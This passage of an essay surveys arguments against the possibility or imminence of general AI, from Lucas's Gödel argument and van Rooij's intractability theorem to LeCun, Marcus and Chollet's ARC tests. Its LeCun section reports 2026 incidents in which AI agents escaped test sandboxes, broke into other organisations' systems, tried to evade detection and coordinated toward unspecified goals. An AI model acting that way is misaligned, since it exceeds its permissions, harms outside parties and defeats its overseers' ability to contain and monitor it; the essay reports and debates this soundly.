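Gebru has made the argument that depends least on claims about what AI cannot do. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper tracing the pursuit of general AI to a group of ideologies that they connect with twentieth-century eugenics. That history is contentious, and even if it were correct, it would not show that general AI is impossible or harmless. Their better argument is that engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose under stated conditions, and nobody can do that for a system meant to do everything for everyone. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined task and stop trying to build general ones. Many of the people who signed the pause letter would accept that conclusion, and not knowing how to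 test these systems matters more as they become more capable.

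## Mathematical arguments, from Gödel's theorem to the 2024 intractability proof

Bender, Koller and Mitchell argued from evidence about language, minds and existing programs, so later programs could count against their arguments. A mathematical proof that machines cannot match people would not have that weakness. J. R. Lucas thought in 1961 that he had one, and a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij published another in 2024. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) distinguishes arguments from uncomputability, which hold that no program could do a task however long it ran, from arguments from intractability, which hold that a program could do it but would take impossibly long. Lucas argued from uncomputability and van Rooij's group from intractability.

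### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He found a way to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers, and used it to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G".

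From this, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, concluded that the mind is not a machine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine can do all the mathematics that a person can. A machine works by fixed rules, so the statements it can establish are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. S can do arithmetic. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5. So there is a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G".
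3. If S proved G, then G would be false, and S would have contradicted itself. So S cannot prove G, and G is true.
4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, so the machine did not match the person after all.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence of its own, and Lucas could repeat the argument.

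Most logicians think Lucas's argument fails at step 4. The reasoning in step 3 shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People have good reasons to trust simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, but a machine can use the same reasons by working in a stronger system. S is supposed to contain all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Nobody could write it out, let alone establish that it is consistent, so the person is no better placed than the machine to see that G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

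Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, and Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, but that hardly shows that they have a mental power he lacks.

People are not reliably consistent either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct once they notice them. But a machine can correct its mistakes too, and Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), a recent restatement of the argument, lists among its assumptions that the person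 never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust the system in question. If the argument works under that assumption, it applies to an ideal mathematician and does not show that any actual person differs from a machine.

### Penrose's reply

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He replied that mathematicians can recognise their errors by shared standards, so the argument should concern what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. If an algorithm produces those results, mathematicians cannot know that it is sound (that everything it proves is true), because they could then use Gödel's reasoning to establish a truth it cannot prove. Penrose found it very hard to believe that natural selection had given people a working algorithm for abstract mathematics that they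 could never recognise as reliable.

That argument appeals to plausibility, and today's AI makes it less plausible. Training has produced neural networks that are very good at mathematics, even though nobody can write down the procedure they follow in a verifiable form.

Penrose also gave a version in which nobody has to inspect the system. In the summary quoted by Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, he supposes that a formal system F captures his reasoning. He knows his reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which adds to F the assumption that he is F, is then sound too, so he knows the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though F′ should include everything he can work out by assuming he is F.

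The weak point is his claim to know that he is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this claim alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the person making it is a machine. If so, the contradiction is no reason to reject the supposition about F. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", which is harsh but close to the majority view.

Lucas wanted to defend free will and moral responsibility against the view that people are mechanisms, and was not writing about the dangers of AI. He allowed that engineers might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own and was neither wholly predictable nor wholly docile, but he proposed to stop calling it a machine. People who fear losing control of AI have this kind of system in mind, and renaming it would not make it safer. Penrose did address forecasts that robots would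 overtake people. He thought computers would never understand anything and, unlike Searle, he thought this would limit what they could do.

### Proof and understanding

The computer proofs of 2026, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, do not refute Lucas. A proof written in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and he never denied that machines could derive even very hard theorems. His claim was about true sentences that a given system cannot derive. The proofs count more against Penrose, who held that mathematicians also rely on non-computable understanding in their ordinary work. If hard proofs required such understanding, programs should not have found so many.

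A defender of Penrose could answer that the programs found proofs without understanding them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, draw a related distinction between formal and intelligible proofs. A formal proof makes every inference explicit, so a machine can check it without anyone grasping the idea. An intelligible proof is the kind mathematicians put on blackboards and in journals. It usually has gaps and often small mistakes, but people can understand it, discuss it and build on it. Readers also don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle they can go through the proof themselves, which nobody can do with 17.4 million lines of Lean. De Toffoli and Duede think that mathematicians may have to reconsider what they want from a proof.

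This is a good distinction, but it doesn't separate people from machines. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad as a new graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted their authors. People can also sometimes extract the idea from an AI's proof. After AI models refuted a major conjecture about computation in October 2026, two computer scientists posted simpler versions of the proof within days.

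De Toffoli and Duede worry about mathematics as a profession. They report that aspiring mathematicians fear for their future and that AI companies have announced breakthroughs without the usual review by other mathematicians. These harms are already happening, and they are serious because AI systems are so good at mathematics.

### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thought is a form of computation, which Lucas denied, and that a program that behaves like a person therefore exists. The paper argues that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a feasible amount of time.

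They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it, b. Out of all the possible behaviours B, only a subset B_s is human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

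$$P(\text{the output of } A \text{ is human-like}) \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time. This low standard strengthens the theorem, because if she cannot reach it, she cannot produce a convincing imitation of a person.

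A problem is intractable if no method solves it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, the number of digits used to describe a situation. If the time grows as n³, doubling n multiplies the work by 8. If it grows as 2ⁿ, each extra digit doubles the work, and at n = 300 the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

To show that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples (x, y), where y is a single binary digit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is not. The proof then goes by contradiction:

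1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to the method, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
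5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, so it solves a problem that has no fast solution. The learning method therefore cannot exist.

Step 5 relies on the unproved assumption that no fast method, even a randomised one, can solve NP-hard problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as completing a large sudoku, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. The assumption must cover randomised methods because the procedure above uses random samples. This makes it slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve fast, and whether P equals NP is still an open question.

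Almost all computer scientists would accept that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first is that many people have looked for a fast method for an NP-hard problem and failed. The second, which impresses him more, is that one such method would make every problem in NP easy.

### The risks they drew from it

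Van Rooij's group concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind or even one coherent part of it, such as language. They called existing systems decoys and predicted that each apparent likeness to people would disappear under rigorous testing.

Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues worried most about damage to science. They argued that psychologists who treat an AI decoy as a model of the mind will get a distorted and impoverished picture of human thought. Some researchers had already proposed using AI systems instead of human participants in experiments. The group also objected to replacing workers with AI, which they said was possible only with a growing number of hidden, badly paid and badly treated workers. They regarded companies' claims that general AI is inevitable as false and misleading. In a later article,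 van Rooij and Guest list dehumanisation and "shoddy science" among the results of mistaking AI systems for minds.

The worry about experiments is reasonable even without the theorem. A psychologist can give the same questions to people and to a model and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the model is a bad substitute for people, even if general AI is possible. Answers that agree on one set of questions may still differ on the next.

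### Guerzhoy's objection

The best-known problem with the theorem is that it uses the letter D for both the distribution of human behaviour, in the story about Dr. Ingenia, and any distribution that a fast program could sample from, in the proof. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that step 2 works only with the second meaning, because the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance don't have to involve people. So the proof rules out a method that learns from *every* such distribution, but not one that learns human behaviour and fails on some of the others.

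Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". Every step still holds, so the proof implies that learning to label photographs is intractable, yet programs learned to do it well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than a mid-grey, which is a trivial task.

Human behaviour also has regularities. Chess players make legal moves and speakers mostly follow grammar, and a learning method that suits such regularities can succeed where a blind search would fail. The neural networks that learned to label photographs, for example, had a design that suited images. Guerzhoy argues that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. He does not claim to have shown that it is, and he agrees that nobody has proved general AI inevitable.

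According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij herself treat it as significant that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the samples. That restricts D, but not nearly enough, because a fast program can also generate data with a cryptographic function designed to make its output unpredictable, and people do not behave like that.

A more promising repair would start from the fact that people can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the proof requires. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps would be part of the data and might make learning easier. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key and the data leave out the key, no machine can learn to predict the result, but neither can another person. This seems right to me, because the proof would need an unlearnable part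 of human behaviour that matters for general intelligence.

The proof would have two further gaps even if it worked for human behaviour. It concerns how the required computation grows as situations get longer, but does not establish the length at which that computation becomes impractical. It also concerns imitation of people, and a system can be very capable, or very dangerous, without behaving like a person. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests that models assign probabilities to cope with data from processes too complex for them to reproduce. A forecaster, for example, can be right about the chance of rain without being able to compute the path of every raindrop.

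### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI models overturned a belief that many computer scientists had used to estimate how much computation hard problems require. The standard example of an NP-hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

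An OpenAI model found a method that needs fewer. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size multiplied by

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. A Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

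This does not affect the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which needs only NP-hardness and the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The new method is still far too slow to contradict that assumption, and P versus NP remains open. But NP-hardness alone never guaranteed that a problem takes exponential time. To reach that conclusion, researchers usually relied on the hypothesis that has now been disproved. Anyone who says that learning human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time now needs a different assumption.

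Fortnow notes that the method behind OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) brings nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and is far from giving a much faster method for all of NP. It also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation therefore weakens the 2024 argument only a little, much less than Guerzhoy's objection does. But the refutation does weaken Gasarch's first reason for believing P ≠ NP, since many people had also failed to beat ETH.

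### Landgrebe and Smith on simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith call general AI mathematically impossible, but their argument is about which models people can obtain. Critics often reply that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. That is true, but nobody is trying to build general AI that way, and a system may not need a perfect model of the brain to do what the brain does.

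Landgrebe and Smith also distrust high test scores. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make a model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests are not evidence that general AI is impossible. Their book is subtitled *AI without Fear*, but its argument would justify a lack of fear only about dangers that require AI to fully match human intelligence.

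### A computability limit as a reason for concern

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the theory of computation in a 2021 paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They considered a checker that could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. No such checker can exist. For any harmless program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T eventually stops, so a perfect checker would also reveal whether T stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence, which could in principle run any program, will be contained.

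Their proof is sound, but their conclusion has much the same weakness as the one van Rooij's group drew. No checker works for every program, but developers need one only for the program they intend to run, and they can refuse to run anything they cannot show to be safe. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, mainly because harm has no precise definition and nobody understands these networks well enough to prove much about what they will do.

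## 2022 to 2026: engineers who say current methods will not get there

Van Rooij's group argued that no form of machine learning could produce general AI. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet, the best-known critics of language models, accept that people can build general AI but think making language models bigger will not be enough. LeCun and Chollet have founded companies to pursue general AI by other methods. The three draw very different conclusions about safety. LeCun sees no danger of an AI takeover. Marcus wants governments to approve powerful AI before companies release it, as they do medicines, and Chollet has worried most about software that manipulates people.

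### LeCun's world models

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central component is a world model, which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s_t is the system's description of the situation at time t, a_t is an action it might take, and f is the world model. The system uses f to simulate several sequences of actions, scores the predicted situations with a cost function, and carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost. A driver can similarly foresee that taking a bend too fast would end in a ditch. LeCun wants machines to learn f mainly from video. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, so he trains the model to predict an abstract description of the next scene rather than every pixel.

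LeCun argues that a language model produces one word after another and never compares the outcomes of different plans. He also thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and he often compares language models with a four-year-old. He estimates that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second in that time. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, to build world models.

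Counting bytes is a poor way to compare what a child sees with the text used to train a language model. Most of what a child sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth still come to understand the world. LeCun's more specific prediction also failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly answer a question about this. His argument is stronger for physical skills, which take more than knowing the answer in words.

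### Compounding errors

In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e. The chance that a run of n steps contains no mistake is then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps about 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

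The calculation is correct if the errors are independent and nobody can undo them, but neither assumption holds in general. Errors often cluster. A model that makes mistakes on 10 percent of the steps in one task out of ten, and none in the other nine, has an average error rate of 1 percent, yet it completes at least 90 percent of its tasks, however long they are.

Correction matters even more. Suppose the system checks every step, catches a share c of its mistakes and redoes those steps. The chance that a mistake survives is then

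$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

If checking catches 95 percent of mistakes, e′ is about 0.0005, and a run of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Coding agents check their work this way when they run their code, read the error messages and try again. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, which was possible because Lean rejects bad steps. If one line in a million had contained an uncorrected mistake, the chance that all 17.4 million lines were right would have been about three in 100 million.

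LeCun's formula is still useful because it shows how much reliability matters. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, which helps explain why the task lengths measured by the evaluation group METR have grown so fast.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

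On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Marcus asked on his blog whether this was a knockout blow for language models.

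Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known reply and listed Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out in one answer, and that some of the harder river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could also write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the impossible puzzles were a real flaw in Apple's test.

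Limits on length do not fully explain the failures, because the models already failed at ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves. LeCun's formula explains them better. With a 1 percent chance of error on each move, a model would solve seven discs 28 percent of the time, eight discs 8 percent of the time, and ten discs 0.003 percent of the time. So scores can drop steeply without a sudden failure of reasoning. The formula does not explain why the models stopped early, though, which remains Apple's most interesting result.

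In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, an IT company, got a small language model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked the model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. They also supplied the strategy, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could have discovered it. But the result refutes the claim that errors must compound until a long run fails, and it didn't require redesigning the model.

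### LeCun on safety

LeCun had called fears of a takeover exaggerated well before he turned against language models, and his new technical arguments have not made him more cautious. In an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In incidents that year, AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the people who had built the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes meant to contain them.

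Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, treats the same incidents as misalignment, because agents tried to evade detection and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of the damage, but an agent that carries out its instructions by means its owners would have forbidden is what Wiener warned about in 1960. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of computer security, which is a reason to doubt that they could contain more capable agents.

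At an event in Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that existing AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that, outside mathematics and software, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He expected progress to come gradually in different fields, with no sudden arrival of a superhuman machine. He also thought that developing AI under proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft.

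Mathematics and software are large exceptions. Software runs banks and power stations, and a system that is unusually good at software can do a lot of damage without understanding much else. The claim that existing AI is too weak also applies only to existing AI, and AMI Labs wants to build something more capable.

LeCun proposes building constraints into future systems. Part of the cost function would consist of fixed guardrails that the machine could not change, and its planner would reject any action predicted to violate them. He considers this safer than a language model, whose developers can only train it to avoid bad answers and hope the training covers every case. The design is sensible, but it depends on the world model predicting harm correctly and on the guardrails covering every important kind of harm. A planner that searches thousands of actions may find one that looks harmless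 only because the world model is wrong about it. LeCun's machine would also pursue explicit objectives by planning ahead, which makes it more like the robot in Russell's coffee problem than today's chatbots are.

LeCun worries more about who controls AI. He expects most people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies in the United States or China to own them all. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, inspect and adapt to their own language and politics. This is a good argument as long as LeCun is right that the models are not very dangerous, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

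### Marcus and the wall

Marcus is a cognitive scientist, formerly at New York University, who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a magazine article from March 2022, he argued that large neural networks recognise patterns without understanding them, so people should rely on them only where rough answers are good enough. In one test he cited, a simulated patient asked GPT-3, "Should I kill myself?" and it answered, "I think you should." He doubted that the steady gains from larger models would continue, and he wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables as algebra does.

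Deep learning did not stall in March 2022, when Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was published. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and models have improved greatly since. Marcus's argument for symbolic methods is stronger, because today's systems get many of their best results by writing and running programs and by checking proofs in Lean.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games it played. ARC Prize describes these as compact notes, in a shorthand of Astra's own, that recorded where objects were, how they worked and which moves to make next. When it could run code, Astra also wrote tools such as a maze solver. This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful, but it counts against his view that neural networks would get stuck without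 them, because the network produced the shorthand without an engineer designing it.

### Marcus on the mathematics results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Marcus (2026) responded on 7 October in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complaining that OpenAI had not revealed its procedure, training methods or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general AI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever".

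*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) partly confirms the complaint. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them. But OpenAI did give a rough failure rate by reporting that the model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent. OpenAI may also have used Lean in training, but only about 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, which makes it less likely that Lean explains the whole achievement. Leech and colleagues also estimate that an average result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to its ordinary subscribers.

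Marcus was more generous about the Riemann hypothesis. On 22 November, two days after the proof was announced, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but he gave several reasons not to read too much into it. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics written over years, and other fields have nothing comparable. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which also changed little outside its own field.

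That comparison is poor, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law and medicine. Marcus's point about checking is much better, as the formula for compounding errors shows. A lawyer who drafts a contract has nothing like Lean to check it. If a model makes one mistake every hundred steps, and the available checks catch only half of its mistakes, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds less than 1 percent of the time.

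Even if current methods work only in fields where results can be checked well, that would not make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years and expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Hacking can also be tested, since an intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked. The mathematician Olle Häggström has a similar fear. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and that recursive self-improvement could therefore begin within months. Mathematics may be a less reliable guide than he suggests, because AI research also requires slow, expensive experiments and good judgement about which ones to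 run.

Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus misjudged what was possible, but so did most mathematicians and forecasters.

### Why Marcus wants regulation

Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to general AI, but he still sees a need for strong laws. In his 2023 post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that a machine does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. He was more worried about mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely used. Such systems can spread false information, help criminals and give bad medical advice. They already exist, so the first factor in the formula for priority is 1.

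In May 2023 he testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He called for a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs, and for an agency to monitor AI systems afterward. He also distrusts the companies, which have incentives to release quickly and promise too much. His case for regulation holds up unusually well when AI improves, because AI would need supervision whether it stays untrustworthy, as he expects, or becomes powerful. After Astra's success he wrote that he felt less confident about what new risks people might face, and he doubted that the world was ready.

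California tested these views in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model contributed to a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

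LeCun campaigned against the bill on social media. He argued that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology, because developers who are liable for whatever others build with their models will stop releasing them. He also said the bill came from imaginary fears about existential risk. Andrew Ng opposed it for similar reasons, as did Meta, LeCun's employer, which had released its own models openly. Marcus supported the bill, though he thought it far too weak. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, also supported it, and all three expected much more from AI than Marcus did. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on the cost of training would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

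The objection about open models was serious, because a developer cannot control what strangers do with a downloaded copy. The objection that the bill addressed imaginary fears was much weaker. People could cause every catastrophe the bill listed by misusing a model with no goals of its own, so someone who dismissed the possibility of general AI and AI takeover could still want the law. LeCun and Marcus agreed about the limits of language models but disagreed about how much harm a limited system can do and how far to trust the companies that sell it.

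### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

François Chollet released Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, in March 2015 and joined Google later that year. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Stripped of its details, his formula is

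$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge built into it, and experience is the practice it has had. In this sense, a person who plays decent chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million games to reach the same level.

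Chollet designed a test to go with the definition. It consists of new coloured-grid puzzles whose rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Melanie Mitchell used a variant of it to compare people with models. Of the later versions, ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses harder grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of the games without instructions on which Astra did so well.

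| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 39% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winning competition entry | 24.03% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with OpenAI's tools |
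| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winning competition entry | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with OpenAI's tools |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard |

The June 2024 record comes from ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, and the spring 2026 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The latest scores are in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Yi-Chia Chen's winning result.

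Early ARC-AGI-3 scores understated what models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Even under the standard conditions, the best score rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent within about half a year. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change", which counts against LeCun's claim that progress is always gradual.

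Chollet was right that larger models alone would not solve his puzzles. GPT-4o, one of the best models of mid-2024, managed only about 5 percent on the original test. Scores jumped when models began to reason at length about each new problem, a kind of adaptation he had said they lacked. But he was wrong about where that adaptation would come from, because the reasoning systems are language models with further training. In 2024 he had called language models an off-ramp on the road to general AI, and *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his complaint that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available language model that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without internet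 access. It learned each game by testing guesses about the rules and keeping files on which ones failed.

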